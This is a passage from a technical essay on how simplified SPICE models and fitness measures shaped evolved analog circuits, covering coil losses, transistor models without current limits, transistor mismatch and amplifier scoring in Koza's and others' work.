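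With 50 ohms in each of seven coils, the low-frequency output falls to 0.851 volts. If the loss were the same across the whole passband, the output at each of the 61 scored points would be 0.149 volts below target. With the tenfold weight, these errors would add about 91 to the evolved ladder's fitness, which was 0.00781.

The actual loss is somewhat higher because it grows with frequency. Near the cutoff, energy passes back and forth between the coils and capacitors more times before it reaches the load, and the windings absorb some of it each time. The uniform ladder's output falls to 0.772 volts at 1,000 Hz. At that frequency, even the ideal version has a margin of only 8 millivolts, which less than 2 ohms per coil would eliminate. The 62-ohm limit at low frequencies is therefore generous.

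The resistance also changes how the fitness measure ranks different filters. A much simpler circuit than the ladder has a single 212-millihenry coil with a 106-nanofarad capacitor to ground at each end. This is a third-order Butterworth filter, a standard textbook design, with the same 1,500 Hz cutoff as the ladder. Under the 1997 formula, the two circuits get the following scores, where lower is better.

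| Filter | Fitness with ideal coils | Fitness with 50 ohms in each coil |
|---|---|---|
| One coil, two capacitors | about 14 | about 18 |
| Seven coils, eight capacitors | about 0.05 | over 90 |

With ideal parts, the ladder scores far better. With lossy coils, the single-coil filter scores much better, even though it still passes nearly 400 millivolts at 2,000 Hz, where the specification allows 1 millivolt. The ladder passes about 0.03 millivolts there, so it is much better at blocking high frequencies, which is the main job of a lowpass filter. It scores worse because it misses the 1-volt target by a moderate amount at 61 points, and each miss carries the heavier weight.

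Adding resistance to the inductors in Koza's original setup without revising the fitness measure, which was designed for ideal parts, could therefore have made the results worse. The single-coil filter's output at low frequencies is 976 millivolts, which is acceptable. A second 50-ohm coil in the same path lowers it to 952 millivolts and puts nearly the whole passband under the heavier weighting. Selection would then strongly favor filters with only one coil in that path.

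Giving every simulated coil the same resistance, regardless of inductance, can introduce another artifact. If each coil has 50 ohms, two 424-millihenry coils in parallel make 212 millihenries with only 25 ohms, and ten 2.12-henry coils make the same inductance with 5 ohms. The PARALLEL function produces such copies in a single step, so evolution would have an easy way around the loss. A real coil with more inductance needs more turns of wire, which also raises its resistance. If the simulation makes resistance proportional to inductance, each 424-millihenry coil has 100 ohms and the pair has 50, the same as a single 212-millihenry coil.

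In filters that rely on resonance, losses also let through signals that the filter should block. A coil and a capacitor in series between the signal path and ground form a trap. At one frequency their reactances cancel, and if both are ideal, they short the signal to ground completely. Cauer's elliptic filters get their steep cutoff from such traps or from equivalent ones in the signal path. An ideal trap alone in the 1997 fixture reduces the output to zero at its resonant frequency, but if the coil has 50 ohms of resistance, 91 millivolts remain. An amplifier after the filter cannot correct this, because it would amplify the unwanted signal along with the wanted one.

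Capacitor losses are much smaller. A good film capacitor loses well under 1% as much energy as a perfect resistor with the same impedance, so the coils cause most of the loss in these filters. A coil's turns also act as a small capacitor. With 50 picofarads of winding capacitance, a 212-millihenry coil resonates at about 49,000 Hz, inside the scored range, and above that frequency it behaves more like a capacitor than an inductor. This does little harm in the ladder because the 212-nanofarad capacitors to ground are some 4,000 times larger than the unwanted 50 picofarads, so each section still blocks almost all of the signal.

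Some researchers included such effects in evolutionary searches early on. Khalifa and Horrocks list two of their earlier papers, from 1994 and 1995, on filters made from preferred values, and a 1996 paper on genetic-algorithm design "Including Parasitic Effects". They say this work applied to circuits with a fixed structure. Such a search can adjust component values to compensate for losses, but it cannot drop a coil or choose a different topology.

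### Whether a flat loss matters

A filter designer could fairly reply that an output of 0.851 volts is acceptable. Passive filters always lose some signal, and if the loss is the same at every passband frequency, an amplifier with a gain of 1.175 restores the level. For most purposes, only the shape of the response matters. On this view, the penalty of 91 arises because the 1997 fitness measure set a stricter target than most users need.

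Khalifa and Horrocks left flat loss unconstrained in their search. They called this acceptable in many applications and said that the extra freedom tends to help the algorithm find more solutions. In their plots for two of the filters with 0.5-decibel ripple, the passband lies about 10 to 12 decibels below the reference level. For a third, it lies near −45 decibels, so only about 0.6% of the voltage gets through.

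Restoring a signal from −45 decibels takes a voltage gain of nearly 180. The amplifier would raise its own input noise by the same factor, and it needs a power supply, which a passive filter does not. The stopband limit must also be relative to the passband. If it were relative to the input, a filter with its passband at −45 decibels would need only another 15 decibels of attenuation to reach a limit of −60. Ignoring flat loss therefore replaces one weak specification with another. Capping it at, say, 6 decibels would keep most of the freedom and exclude the worst cases.

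The reply also applies only to the flat part of the loss. With 50-ohm coils, the uniform ladder's output is 0.851 volts at low frequencies and 0.772 volts at 1,000 Hz. Amplifying by 1.175 returns the low frequencies to 1 volt, but the output at 1,000 Hz reaches only 0.907 volts and still fails. Designers can correct this too, using a method called predistortion. They choose component values that would give too much output near the cutoff if the parts were ideal, so that the losses bring the response down to the intended shape. The filter then has a larger flat loss, which the amplifier makes up. An evolutionary search could discover the same compensation, provided its simulation includes the losses.

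The human design that Koza's group used for comparison also assumes lossless parts. With ideal parts, the elliptic filter behind the 970-millivolt limit dips to exactly that level within the passband, so any winding resistance puts it outside the limit. An engineer would build a version with less ripple to leave room for the losses. Lossless coils are a reasonable starting point for choosing a topology, whether the filter is evolved or from a textbook. The evolved filter still needs someone to allow for real parts and check that the design continues to work.

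At audio frequencies, that engineer might well avoid coils altogether. Operational amplifiers (general-purpose amplifiers sold as single parts) can behave like coils when combined with resistors and capacitors, which are small, cheap and close to ideal. In their patent, Koza and colleagues describe functions for inserting operational amplifiers into a growing circuit, so the method could build such filters. The 1997 lowpass problem allowed only coils and capacitors, so every steep filter needed several coils.

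## Transistor models without physical limits

Amplifiers, computational circuits and sensors need transistors, which SPICE models in much more detail than coils. Its standard bipolar transistor model has about 40 parameters, which cover gain, resistance, speed and the effects of temperature, but none of them sets a maximum current. A simulated transistor also stays at the temperature the user chose, however much power it dissipates, and all transistors of one type are identical.

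### What the model computes

In an NPN bipolar transistor, a small current into the base controls a larger current from the collector to the emitter. In a PNP transistor, all the currents and voltages are reversed. Koza's group used SPICE models of the 2N3904, a cheap and very common NPN transistor, and the 2N3906, its PNP counterpart.

SPICE's equations for both come from a model named after Hermann Gummel and H. K. Poon. According to Vogt and colleagues, all three bipolar models in ngspice build on it. At its core is an exponential:

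$$I_C \approx I_S\, e^{V_{BE}/V_T}$$

Here $I_C$ is the collector current, $V_{BE}$ is the voltage between base and emitter, and $I_S$ is a tiny constant that depends on the transistor. The thermal voltage, $V_T$, is about 25.85 millivolts at 27°C. Each increase of about 60 millivolts in $V_{BE}$ therefore multiplies the current by ten.

The rest of the model adds corrections. TU Delft's *Bipolar transistors* presents the model as an intrinsic transistor with a resistance in series with each of the three terminals. Other parameters describe the charge that the transistor stores, which limits its speed and affects the AC and transient analyses but not a DC sweep.

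Most of these corrections have no effect unless the user supplies values for them. By default, the three resistances and the charge storage are zero, the gain is 100 and $I_S$ is $10^{-16}$ amperes. A transistor with these defaults carries 58 microamperes at a base-emitter voltage of 0.7 volts and 6.3 amperes at 1 volt. At 5 volts, the equation gives about $10^{68}$ amperes.

Fairchild Semiconductor's *NPN General Purpose Amplifier* (2001), a datasheet for the 2N3904, includes much more realistic SPICE parameters. The base resistance is 10 ohms and the collector resistance is 1 ohm. The parameter closest to a current limit, IKF, is 66.78 milliamperes. Above roughly this current, the gain falls and the collector current rises more slowly with base voltage, but the simulated transistor never stops working. Koza's group may have used other values, but none would have set a maximum current, because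 the model has no parameter for one.

The same list gives ISE, a leakage current in the base, as 6.734. This must be a misprint that left out the "f" for femto, which follows the same digits in $I_S$. SPICE would read the value as 6.734 amperes and use it to simulate the transistor.

### Ratings and heat

Manufacturers publish the limits that the equations lack. Philips Semiconductors' *NPN switching transistor 2N3904* (1999) lists some that Fairchild does not.

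| Limit for a 2N3904 | Fairchild Semiconductor | Philips Semiconductors |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous collector current | 200 mA | 200 mA |
| Peak collector current | not listed | 300 mA |
| Peak base current | not listed | 100 mA |
| Power at 25°C | 625 mW | 500 mW |
| Internal temperature | 150°C | 150°C |
| Collector-emitter voltage | 40 V | 40 V |
| Reverse emitter-base voltage | 6 V | 6 V |

Adding maximum current and voltage ratings to a transistor model does not necessarily change the simulation. In LTspice, a free SPICE program from Analog Devices, users can add a maximum collector current and a maximum voltage to a model. According to the LTspice help page *Q. Bipolar Transistor*, the program displays these ratings to help users pick a part, but they do not directly affect the simulated behavior.

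Voltage limits matter even when nothing burns out. A real base-emitter junction breaks down and conducts when the reverse voltage exceeds about 6 volts. The Berkeley SPICE3 transistor model has no breakdown parameters, so its junction blocks current at any reverse voltage. A circuit with a 15-volt supply could rely on this without carrying much current.

Heat can cause simulation errors even when a transistor operates well within its ratings. SPICE simulates the whole circuit at 27°C by default. The user can set another temperature, even for a single transistor, but the program does not calculate how hot each one gets. Fairchild gives a thermal resistance of 200°C per watt for the 2N3904 in its usual plastic package, so each milliwatt warms the silicon by 0.2°C.

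Suppose a transistor carries 1 milliampere with 15 volts across it, and the rest of the circuit holds its base-emitter voltage fixed. It dissipates 15 milliwatts and warms by 3°C. According to SPICE's temperature equations with the Fairchild parameters, this warming raises the current by about 22%. The extra current produces more heat, and the real transistor settles about 30% above the simulated current. If it starts at 3 milliamperes, it goes into thermal runaway, in which the current keeps climbing until something else in the circuit limits it or the transistor fails.

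Engineers normally prevent thermal runaway with an emitter resistor, which reduces the base-emitter voltage as the current rises. Thermal runaway cannot occur in a simulation without self-heating, so an evolved circuit gains nothing from this protection.

More complete transistor models can account for heating. Philips' *Usage of Mextram 504* (2002) discusses how to include both a transistor's own heat and the heat it receives from its neighbors. A newer model does not necessarily include these effects. LTspice also offers VBIC, an extended successor to the Gummel-Poon model, but its version omits self-heating.

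### Forsten's inverter

A small experiment by the hobbyist Henrik Forsten shows what a search can do when transistor models have no physical limits. His evolutionary program generates random circuits, simulates them in ngspice and mutates the better ones. It differs from Koza's genetic programming, which evolves program trees that grow a circuit from an embryo.

Forsten wanted an inverter, a circuit whose output is high when its input is low and vice versa. He allowed at most four components, chosen from 2N3904 and 2N3906 transistors and resistors between 0.1 ohms and 10 megohms, and a single 5-volt supply. He calculated fitness from a DC sweep of the input from 0 to 5 volts, with the output supposed to switch at 2.5 volts. He did not test how fast the circuit switched or how much current it used.

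The last big improvement came in generation 78, nine minutes into the run, when evolution rewired one transistor and removed another that had been permanently off. At generation 2049, after six and a half hours, the circuit had a resistor and three transistors, one of which did nothing. The rest looked much like a CMOS inverter, the standard two-transistor inverter in digital chips.

The circuit resembles a CMOS circuit but uses bipolar transistors, whose bases conduct like diodes, whereas the gate of a CMOS transistor draws almost no steady current. Forsten plotted the currents and found that the circuit drew up to 200 milliamperes from the supply. With the input at 5 volts, 210 milliamperes flowed into the base of one 2N3904 transistor.

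The supply current is within Fairchild's continuous limit for a single collector, but it is far higher than an inverter with no load should draw. The base current is more than twice the 100-milliampere peak that Philips Semiconductors allows. If that transistor's emitter is at ground, as the CMOS layout suggests, about 1.05 watts enters through its base. With a thermal resistance of 200°C per watt, the silicon would reach about 235°C in a room at 25°C. Semiconductor Components Industries' *2N3903, 2N3904 General Purpose Transistors* (2012) permits 1.5 watts if the outside of the package stays at 25°C, so a very good heat sink might remove enough heat, but the base current would still exceed its limit.

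The size of the current also suggests that the input goes straight to the transistor's base. Subtracting roughly 0.8 volts for the junction leaves 4.2 volts, which at 210 milliamperes implies a total resistance of 20 ohms, a plausible base resistance for a SPICE model of this transistor. With Fairchild's value of 10 ohms, the same connection would draw about 400 milliamperes. If so, only the base resistance in the transistor model limits the current. A check on the supply alone would miss this current, because the input source provides it.

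The four-component limit allowed other designs. An engineer could build an inverter from one 2N3904, a 10-kilo-ohm resistor from the supply to the collector, and an input voltage divider with 10 kilo-ohms in series and 3.5 kilo-ohms to ground. This inverter switches between roughly 2.25 and 2.5 volts and draws at most 0.5 milliamperes from the supply and 0.43 milliamperes from the input. Forsten's circuit may switch more sharply and so score better, but it has no other advantage that the sweep could detect.

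Forsten concluded that a search that ignores power will tend to produce wasteful circuits, because using a lot of power is easier than using a little. A voltage reference that he evolved from the same parts was also wasteful. The two circuits show that the fault can appear within minutes in a circuit of four parts, but not how common it is, since both are single examples from an unfinished program.

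### Identical transistors

A netlist usually describes a transistor type once and refers to that description wherever the type appears:

```
Q1 3 1 0 Q2N3904
Q2 4 1 0 Q2N3904
.MODEL Q2N3904 NPN (IS=6.734F BF=416.4 IKF=66.78M RB=10 RC=1)
```

Q1 and Q2 form a current mirror, with their bases at node 1 and their emitters at ground. Because they share one set of parameters, SPICE computes exactly the same current for both whenever their collector voltages are equal.

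Real transistors of the same type vary. Fairchild guarantees that a 2N3904 has a gain between 100 and 300 at 10 milliamperes, whereas every transistor simulated with Fairchild's parameters has a gain of about 160 at that current, once the misprint is corrected. The base-emitter voltage of a fully switched-on 2N3904 can be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85 volts at the same current. Those limits cover all production. Within one batch, the voltages are usually within several millivolts of each other, and neighboring transistors on a chip commonly match to a millivolt or better.

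A switch or a simple amplifier stage tolerates an error of a few millivolts, but circuits that obtain their result by comparing two transistors do not. These include the usual designs for temperature sensors, voltage references and computational circuits.

A typical temperature sensor runs two matched transistors at the same current, one with eight times the area of the other. Their base-emitter voltages then differ by

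$$\Delta V_{BE}=V_T\ln 8$$

which is about 54 millivolts at 27°C and grows by 0.18 millivolts per degree. If the two transistors are mismatched by 1 millivolt, the reading is wrong by more than 5°C. The same difference is at the heart of a bandgap voltage reference. A single base-emitter voltage falls by about 2 millivolts per degree, so the designer amplifies the difference about 11 times and adds it, and the sum stays near 1.2 volts at any temperature. The amplification turns a 1-millivolt mismatch into 11 millivolts, or nearly 1% of the output.

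Computational circuits depend on matched transistors because they use the exponential relation between a transistor's current and its base-emitter voltage. The voltage is proportional to the logarithm of the current. To take a cube root, a designer can convert the input current into this voltage, divide it by three, and use a second transistor to convert the result back into a current. Both transistors must have the same saturation current $I_S$, or the circuit must correct for the difference.

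### Mismatch in the cube root circuit

The cube root circuit that Koza and colleagues evolved in 1997 contained 36 transistors and 12 resistors. In the simulation, all transistors of the same type were identical and at the same temperature. If the rest of the circuit fixes a transistor's base-emitter voltage, a mismatch of $\delta$ multiplies its current by $e^{\delta/V_T}$, where $V_T$ is the thermal voltage. For an input of 125 millivolts, the correct output is 500 millivolts. If that output is proportional to the current in one mismatched transistor, the error is $500(e^{\delta/V_T} - 1)$ millivolts.

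| Mismatch | Change in current | Output instead of 500 mV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mV | 0.4% | 502 mV |
| 1 mV | 3.9% | 520 mV |
| 2 mV | 8.0% | 540 mV |
| 5 mV | 21% | 607 mV |
| 10 mV | 47% | 736 mV |

Mismatches also accumulate. If a current passes through nine mirrors in a row, each with a random mismatch of typically 2 millivolts, the combined error is typically 6 millivolts, because independent errors add as the square root of their number. That changes the current by about 26%. Unequal temperatures have the same effect as mismatched parts. In separate packages, a transistor that dissipates 3 milliwatts more than its partner is 0.6°C warmer, which is equivalent to another millivolt of mismatch.

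These figures are for the unfavorable case. An emitter resistor that drops 250 millivolts reduces the effect of a 1-millivolt mismatch from 3.9% to under 0.4%, and some of the evolved circuit's 12 resistors may work this way. The effect also depends on where the mismatch is. In the logarithmic design, the division by three also applies to an error in the input transistor, so 1 millivolt there changes the output by only 1.3%.

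A circuit can reasonably rely on matched transistors. Chip designers routinely do this because transistors made side by side are nearly identical. The 2N3904 and 2N3906, however, are sold individually. A circuit simulated with them combines the parameters of separate parts with slightly closer matching than even transistors on the same chip achieve.

To check whether a finished circuit depends on perfectly matched transistors, the user gives each of the 36 transistors its own model, varies $I_S$ at random by about 8% (equivalent to 2 millivolts), and repeats the DC sweep a hundred times with new random values. If the output stays close to the cube root in nearly all of the sweeps, the circuit does not depend on perfect matching. The hundred sweeps take half a minute at the 1997 average of 0.3 seconds per circuit, but running them for every candidate would have stretched a two-day run to more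 than six months.

### A faster simulator without voltages

These examples don't show what proportion of evolved circuits fail when a more complete model replaces the one used in the search. Žaloudek and Sekanina measured this for digital circuits in *Transistor-Level Evolution of Digital Circuits Using a Special Circuit Simulator*. They evolved circuits with a very simple simulator and then tested the winners in SPICE. Their search used only mutation, applied to strings of integers that list each transistor's type and connections.

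The simple simulator assigns each point in a circuit one of six levels instead of a numerical voltage: strong 1, weak 1, strong 0, weak 0, disconnected or undefined. The program follows the signal from the supply through every transistor that is switched on and weakens it where the wrong type of transistor would degrade it. It then traces the other signals, including those from ground. If a 1 and a 0 meet at the same point, the program registers a short circuit and marks the output as undefined. A correct output adds 1 to the fitness, a correct but weak one adds 0.75, a disconnected one adds 0.5, and an undefined one subtracts 0.5.

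This was about 209 times faster than SPICE on one test problem. Žaloudek and Sekanina knew the simulator was imperfect, so they also banned connections that experienced designers avoid, such as linking a PMOS transistor (the type that passes a 1 well and a 0 badly) to ground. For the final check, they ran steady-state and transient simulations in SPICE at several speeds and loads.

The simplest gates caused few problems, and the search mostly rediscovered standard designs. An evolved exclusive-or gate worked in SPICE with input signals as short as 1.5 nanoseconds while driving up to ten other gates. Results for larger circuits were much worse.

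| Circuit | Transistors allowed | Runs | Perfect score in the simple simulator | Also correct in SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchable NAND/NOR gate | 10 | 100 | 100 | 33 |
| Two-way selector | 15 | 100 | 100 | 49 |
| Two-way selector | 8 | 100 | 95 | 19 |
| One-bit adder | 30 | 20 | 17 | 4 |
| One-bit adder | 25 | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| One-bit adder | 23 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| One-bit adder | 21 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

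Of the 100 NAND/NOR circuits, 55 were wrong in SPICE for just one of the eight input combinations, 11 for two and one for four. The signals often had roughly the right shape but were badly degraded at particular inputs. Žaloudek and Sekanina attribute this to physical characteristics of transistors that their simulator does not model.

The search stopped at the first circuit with a perfect score, whether or not that circuit would later pass in SPICE, so it did not particularly favor faulty circuits. Tighter size limits seem to have raised the failure rate. About half of the accepted selectors passed in SPICE when 15 transistors were allowed, compared with a fifth when the limit was eight, possibly because a small circuit has less room for transistors that restore a weakened signal. The adder results suggest the same pattern, but only three of the adders tested in SPICE had 23 or fewer transistors.

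The shortcut was still worthwhile for the NAND/NOR gate. The search was 209 times faster than one with SPICE, and one run in three produced a circuit that worked in SPICE, so it was roughly 70 times faster per working circuit. This estimate assumes that a search with SPICE would need as many generations and always succeed. It also leaves out the final SPICE tests, which add little time because each run produces only one circuit to test.

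## Amplifiers scored without limits on offset, current or power

Of the properties on a typical amplifier data sheet, the fitness measure for the 1997 amplifier covered only gain, output offset and distortion. It derived all three from the output at five steady input voltages and did not account for the current the amplifier drew from its supplies or through its input.

### What a data sheet specifies

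Most amplifier data sheets describe operational amplifiers. In *Op Amp Applications Handbook*, Jung (2005) calls the earliest ones general-purpose, DC-coupled, high-gain, inverting feedback amplifiers. A DC-coupled amplifier responds to steady voltages as well as changing ones, and an inverting amplifier's output falls when its input rises. Feedback returns part of the output to the input, so that two resistors set the overall gain, provided the amplifier's own gain before feedback is much larger.

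A data sheet gives the offset as the small input voltage that brings the output to zero, so that amplifiers with different gains can be compared. In precision work, an input offset of a few hundred microvolts can outweigh all the other errors. Input bias current also causes an error because it flows through whatever is connected to the input. For example, 80 nanoamperes through 1 megaohm produces an error of 80 millivolts.

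The group returned to amplifiers in 2004 with a much longer list of requirements.

| Property | What it describes | In the 1997 score | In the 2004 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | amplification without strong feedback | yes | yes |
| Offset | error when the input is zero | yes | yes |
| Distortion | change in the shape of the signal | yes | yes, by comparing waveforms |
| Input bias current | steady current into the inputs | no | yes |
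| Supply current | current drawn from the power supplies | no | yes |
| Output swing | how far the output can move | no | yes |
| Load performance | whether the output holds up under different loads | no | yes |
| Unity-gain bandwidth | frequency at which the gain has fallen to 1 | no | yes |
| Phase margin | how far the amplifier is from oscillating under feedback | no | yes |
| Noise, temperature drift | unwanted signal, change with heat | no | no |

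Bennett and Koza (2000), in *Automatic synthesis, placement, and routing of an amplifier circuit*, scored a 60-decibel amplifier on gain, offset, distortion and the area of its automatic layout. Limiting area favors fewer and smaller parts but does not prevent them from carrying too much current.

The patent by Koza and colleagues describes an earlier genetic algorithm for operational amplifiers that already included power in its score. It chose from 24 hand-designed topologies and solved a set of constraints that kept every transistor in its proper operating range. Those topologies were already known to amplify, so the algorithm could focus on improving their performance. Koza's group also used the search to find the topology.

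### The feedback embryo and the 1997 score

The embryo for the 1997 amplifier included a feedback resistor from the output to the input side. If the evolving part has a gain of $A$ and its input draws no current, a source resistor $R_S$ and a feedback resistor $R_F$ give an overall gain of

$$G=\frac{A\,R_F}{R_F+(1+A)\,R_S}$$

$G$ cannot exceed $R_F/R_S$, however large $A$ becomes. The embryo's limit of 120 decibels corresponds to a ratio of one million, for example with $R_F$ at 1 gigaohm and $R_S$ at 1 kilohm. With such weak feedback, the score depends almost entirely on the evolved circuit's own gain.

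The winning circuit had 25 transistors and an overall gain of 96.2 decibels, or 64,860. By the formula, its gain without feedback was about 69,400, so the feedback reduced it by only 0.6 decibels.

To compute the fitness, Koza's group took SPICE's output at five evenly spaced input voltages and added four penalties:

$$F=P_{\text{gain}}+0.1\,|V_0|+|s_1-s|+|s_2-s|$$

Here $s$ is the slope of a straight line between the two end points, which gives the gain, and $P_{\text{gain}}$ is the shortfall from the target gain. $V_0$ is the output in volts at zero input. $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the slopes over the first and last of the four steps in the sweep, and both equal $s$ if the amplifier is linear.

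The winning circuit's output offset was 7.44 volts, which the group called acceptable. At a weight of 0.1, this added a penalty of 0.744 to the fitness. Even if the formula counts the gain shortfall in decibels, which gives gain the least influence at this level, a 9% increase in gain would have improved the score as much as removing the entire offset, and doubling the gain would have improved it as much as a 60-volt reduction in offset. With supplies of +15 and −15 volts, as in the 2004 tests, the output can't rest more than 15 volts from zero, so the offset penalty could never exceed 1.5.

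An earlier amplifier from the same group had a gain of 60 decibels and an offset of 0.2 volts. Koza and colleagues report a fitness of 0.178 for it. If the offset carried the same weight, it contributed 0.02 of that total.

### Whether 7.44 volts was acceptable

An output offset of 7.44 volts is a serious defect. With 15-volt supplies, it leaves at most 7.56 volts of room above the resting point, so a symmetrical signal can reach only about half the amplitude it could if the output rested at zero.

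The same circuit has a low offset when it is measured at the input, as on data sheets. Dividing the output offset of 7.44 volts by the gain of 64,860 gives an input offset of about 115 microvolts. The 60-decibel amplifier has an output offset of only 0.2 volts, but its input offset is 200 microvolts. The commercial LM124 typically has an input offset of about 2 millivolts. If input offset is the right standard, the group was right to accept the circuit's offset, and the flaw was in the fitness measure, which penalized offset at the output, where it grows with the gain.

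The 115-microvolt figure comes from a simulation in which all transistors of one type are identical. If a mismatch in the input stage of a physical circuit shifted the input by 1 millivolt, the output would have to move by 65 volts to follow it. Instead, it would get stuck near one of the supply voltages, and the circuit would amplify nothing. The embryo's feedback is too weak to prevent this.

Commercial operational amplifiers would behave the same way with so little feedback, so engineers use more. With resistors that set the overall gain to 100, an input offset of 1 millivolt moves the output by only about 0.1 volts. The evolved amplifier might also work well in such a circuit, provided the strong feedback did not make it oscillate. The search never selected for phase margin, which measures how close an amplifier is to oscillating, because a DC sweep contains no information about phase.

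The score did not penalize high current either. For a single transistor driving a load $R_L$, the voltage gain is at most roughly $I_C R_L/V_T$, where $V_T$ is the thermal voltage of about 26 millivolts. With a 1-kilo-ohm load, that is about 39 at 1 milliampere and 390 at 10 milliamperes. Raising the current in an output stage tenfold is thus an easy way to add 20 decibels of gain. Power consumption also rises tenfold, but this does not lower the fitness. The 1997 result does not establish that the amplifier used this shortcut.

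### A sweep range that does not fit the gain

The 1997 paper on the eight design problems gives the DC sweep range as −10 to +10 millivolts. At a gain of 64,860, a 10-millivolt input would produce an output of about 650 volts. Resistors and transistors running on 15-volt supplies cannot produce a steady output that high, even under SPICE's idealized equations.

If the figures were correct, the simulator must have returned voltages that did not solve the circuit's equations, and the amplifier's entire score was a simulator artifact.

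A misprint of millivolts for microvolts is at least as plausible. With a range of −10 to +10 microvolts, the output would move 0.65 volts either side of its resting point of 7.44 volts, from about 6.8 to 8.1 volts, which ordinary supplies allow. A range in millivolts would suit the easier 60-decibel problem, where 10 millivolts become 10 volts, and the description of the harder problem may have kept that range.

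*Evolution Using Genetic Programming of a Low-Distortion 96 Decibel Operational Amplifier* (Koza, Bennett and colleagues, 1997) is a separate paper about this amplifier. Its abstract repeats the ratio of 64,860 to 1, so the gain is probably not the misprint, but it gives no sweep range. Without the range that SPICE actually ran, the inconsistency is not evidence of an artifact, and the case against the amplifier depends on its untested properties.

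### Why a plain wire can beat an amplifier

Giving offset and distortion as much weight as gain creates the plain-wire trap described earlier.

Suppose each goal adds between 0 (full success) and 1 (the worst case) to the score. The target gain is 40 decibels, the worst offset is 15 volts and the worst distortion is 100%.

| Circuit | Gain penalty | Offset penalty | Distortion penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
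| Plain wire | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| One badly placed transistor: 10 dB, 9 V, 20% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.55 |
| Reasonable amplifier: 30 dB, 3 V, 5% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The reasonable amplifier has the best score, but evolution has to reach it through cruder ones. With equal weights, the wire scores better than the single transistor, so selection tends to eliminate the circuits that could have led to something better.

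Koza and colleagues dealt with this in the 2004 project by making gain the most important goal and heavily rewarding the first 10 decibels. Ten decibels is an amplification of only about 3.2, which even a single poorly used transistor can provide. In the example above, an extra penalty of 1 for any circuit below 10 decibels would raise the wire's total to 2.00 and leave the transistor at 1.55, so selection would favor the transistor.

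The threshold is deliberately low, because a reward that began at the full 40 decibels would not distinguish a wire from a transistor that amplifies by a factor of three. In the run that the group describes in detail, circuits with at least 10 decibels of gain appeared within the first two generations. Every candidate contained a fixed differential pair, a standard input stage that responds to the difference between two inputs, which helped them reach that gain early.

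### Sixteen requirements and five test fixtures

The project's eventual targets were commercial amplifiers such as the LM124, but the published runs had the easier target of 40 decibels of gain. These runs used five test fixtures to measure the 16 elements of fitness.

| Fixture | What it measured |
|---|---|
| Non-inverting | gain, unity-gain bandwidth and phase margin |
| Inverting | the same three properties with the inputs exchanged |
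| Bias current | current into the input, from the voltage it produces across large resistors |
| Offset | output with no signal and a wire as the feedback path |
| Waveform | first 10 dB of gain, shape and size of the output, output swing, offset and behavior under two loads |

Comparing the results from the first two fixtures also showed whether swapping the inputs reversed the output, as it should in a differential amplifier. The required bandwidth was 900 kilohertz.

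The offset test was more useful than the one in 1997 because high gain no longer exaggerated the error. The output was wired directly back to the inverting input, so it settled close to the input offset voltage.

The fixtures also had some impractical parts. The non-inverting one paired a 1-megaohm feedback resistor with a 100-farad capacitor, giving a time constant of 100 million seconds, or about three years. This lets the feedback hold the output at a sensible steady voltage while barely affecting the signal, so SPICE can measure the amplifier's own gain. Measuring a real amplifier with that fixture would take far too long, but the gain is not an artifact, because the capacitor belongs to the measuring equipment and an engineer can measure the same gain by other means.

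The waveform fixture applied a 10-microvolt signal to each input, one at 5 hertz and the other at 3 hertz. The ideal output is the amplified difference between them. To compare shapes, the group used the direction cosine:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\int g(t)\,v(t)\,dt}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $g$ is the ideal output, $v$ is the actual output, and the double bars denote the overall size of a signal, the square root of its integrated square. The result is 1 if the two waveforms have the same shape, whatever their sizes. A wire that simply passes on the 5-hertz signal would score about 0.71, because this signal makes up half of the power in the ideal difference. A test of shape alone would therefore be fairly generous to a wire. The gain ratio, which compares the sizes, would expose it immediately. Against a target gain of 100, the wire's ratio is about 0.007 instead of 1.

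To combine such different quantities, the group assigned the same penalty, 30,000, to the worst likely value of each element except the first 10 decibels. Once a circuit met a requirement such as the limit on bias current, that penalty dropped to zero and further improvement did not change the score. This removed many of the trade-offs that a single weighted sum would otherwise create. For example, a bias current of 1 nanoampere could not make up for poor gain. The few waveform comparisons gave even a satisfactory amplifier a small penalty, since no real output matches the ideal exactly.

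### The amplifier that drew 30 milliamperes

The run met its requirements a few at a time. In generation 17, a core appeared that linked the differential pair to a transistor, a resistor, the positive supply and the output. A current mirror added between generations 18 and 29 helped the circuit reach the right gain ratio and output swing. New current sources or mirrors brought the bias current within its limit in generation 104 and the offset within its limit in generation 113.

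The best circuit, from generation 120, missed only the requirement on supply current. If its 30 milliamperes flow from the +15-volt supply to the −15-volt supply, the amplifier uses 0.9 watts without a signal. The four amplifiers on an LM124 chip typically draw about 0.7 milliamperes together.

The circuit diagram suggests that nearly all the excess current flows through R1, the 521-ohm resistor in the core. If R1 connects the positive supply to an output near zero volts, it carries 28.8 milliamperes.

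This would also explain why the current was hard to remove. Such a resistor must supply the load current when the output rises. With a 2-kilo-ohm load and a 15-volt supply, 521 ohms allow the output to reach 11.9 volts. A resistor ten times as large would cut its share of the supply current to 2.9 milliamperes, but the highest output would fall to 4.2 volts. Engineers usually avoid this trade-off by using two output transistors, one that pushes current into the load and one that pulls it out. Finding that arrangement requires a coordinated change in topology, because increasing the resistance alone reduces both the supply current and the output swing.

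The scoring made it easy for the excess supply current to persist. Koza and colleagues note that the penalty for it was smaller than the sum of all the errors. Giving each element of the score the same worst-case penalty weights them equally only if the group chooses a sensible worst case for each one. Suppose the penalty is proportional to current and reaches 30,000 at the worst case. The penalty for 30 milliamperes is then only 90 if the worst case is set at 10 amperes, but 9,000 if it is set at 100 milliamperes. Random circuits can draw enormous currents, so a scale that suits the first generation may be useless for the last. A separate rule removed circuits with excessive current, but this amplifier evidently passed.

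For the second run, the group used a worst case for supply current that it considered arguably more realistic, and the best circuit met that requirement. This suggests that the scale was part of the original problem, though two runs are too few to separate its effect from chance.

That circuit missed only the limit on input bias current, with 112 nanoamperes when at most 80 were allowed. In a bipolar input stage, the bias current is the collector current divided by the transistor's current gain. If that gain is 100, the collector current is 11.2 microamperes and would have to fall to 8 to meet the limit. This would also reduce the stage's amplification by nearly 30%, so other parts of the circuit would have to make up for it. Neither failure is a simulator artifact, because SPICE computed the currents and the fitness measure counted the excesses against the circuits, although in 1997 they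 would have gone unrecorded.

### Five ideal current sources

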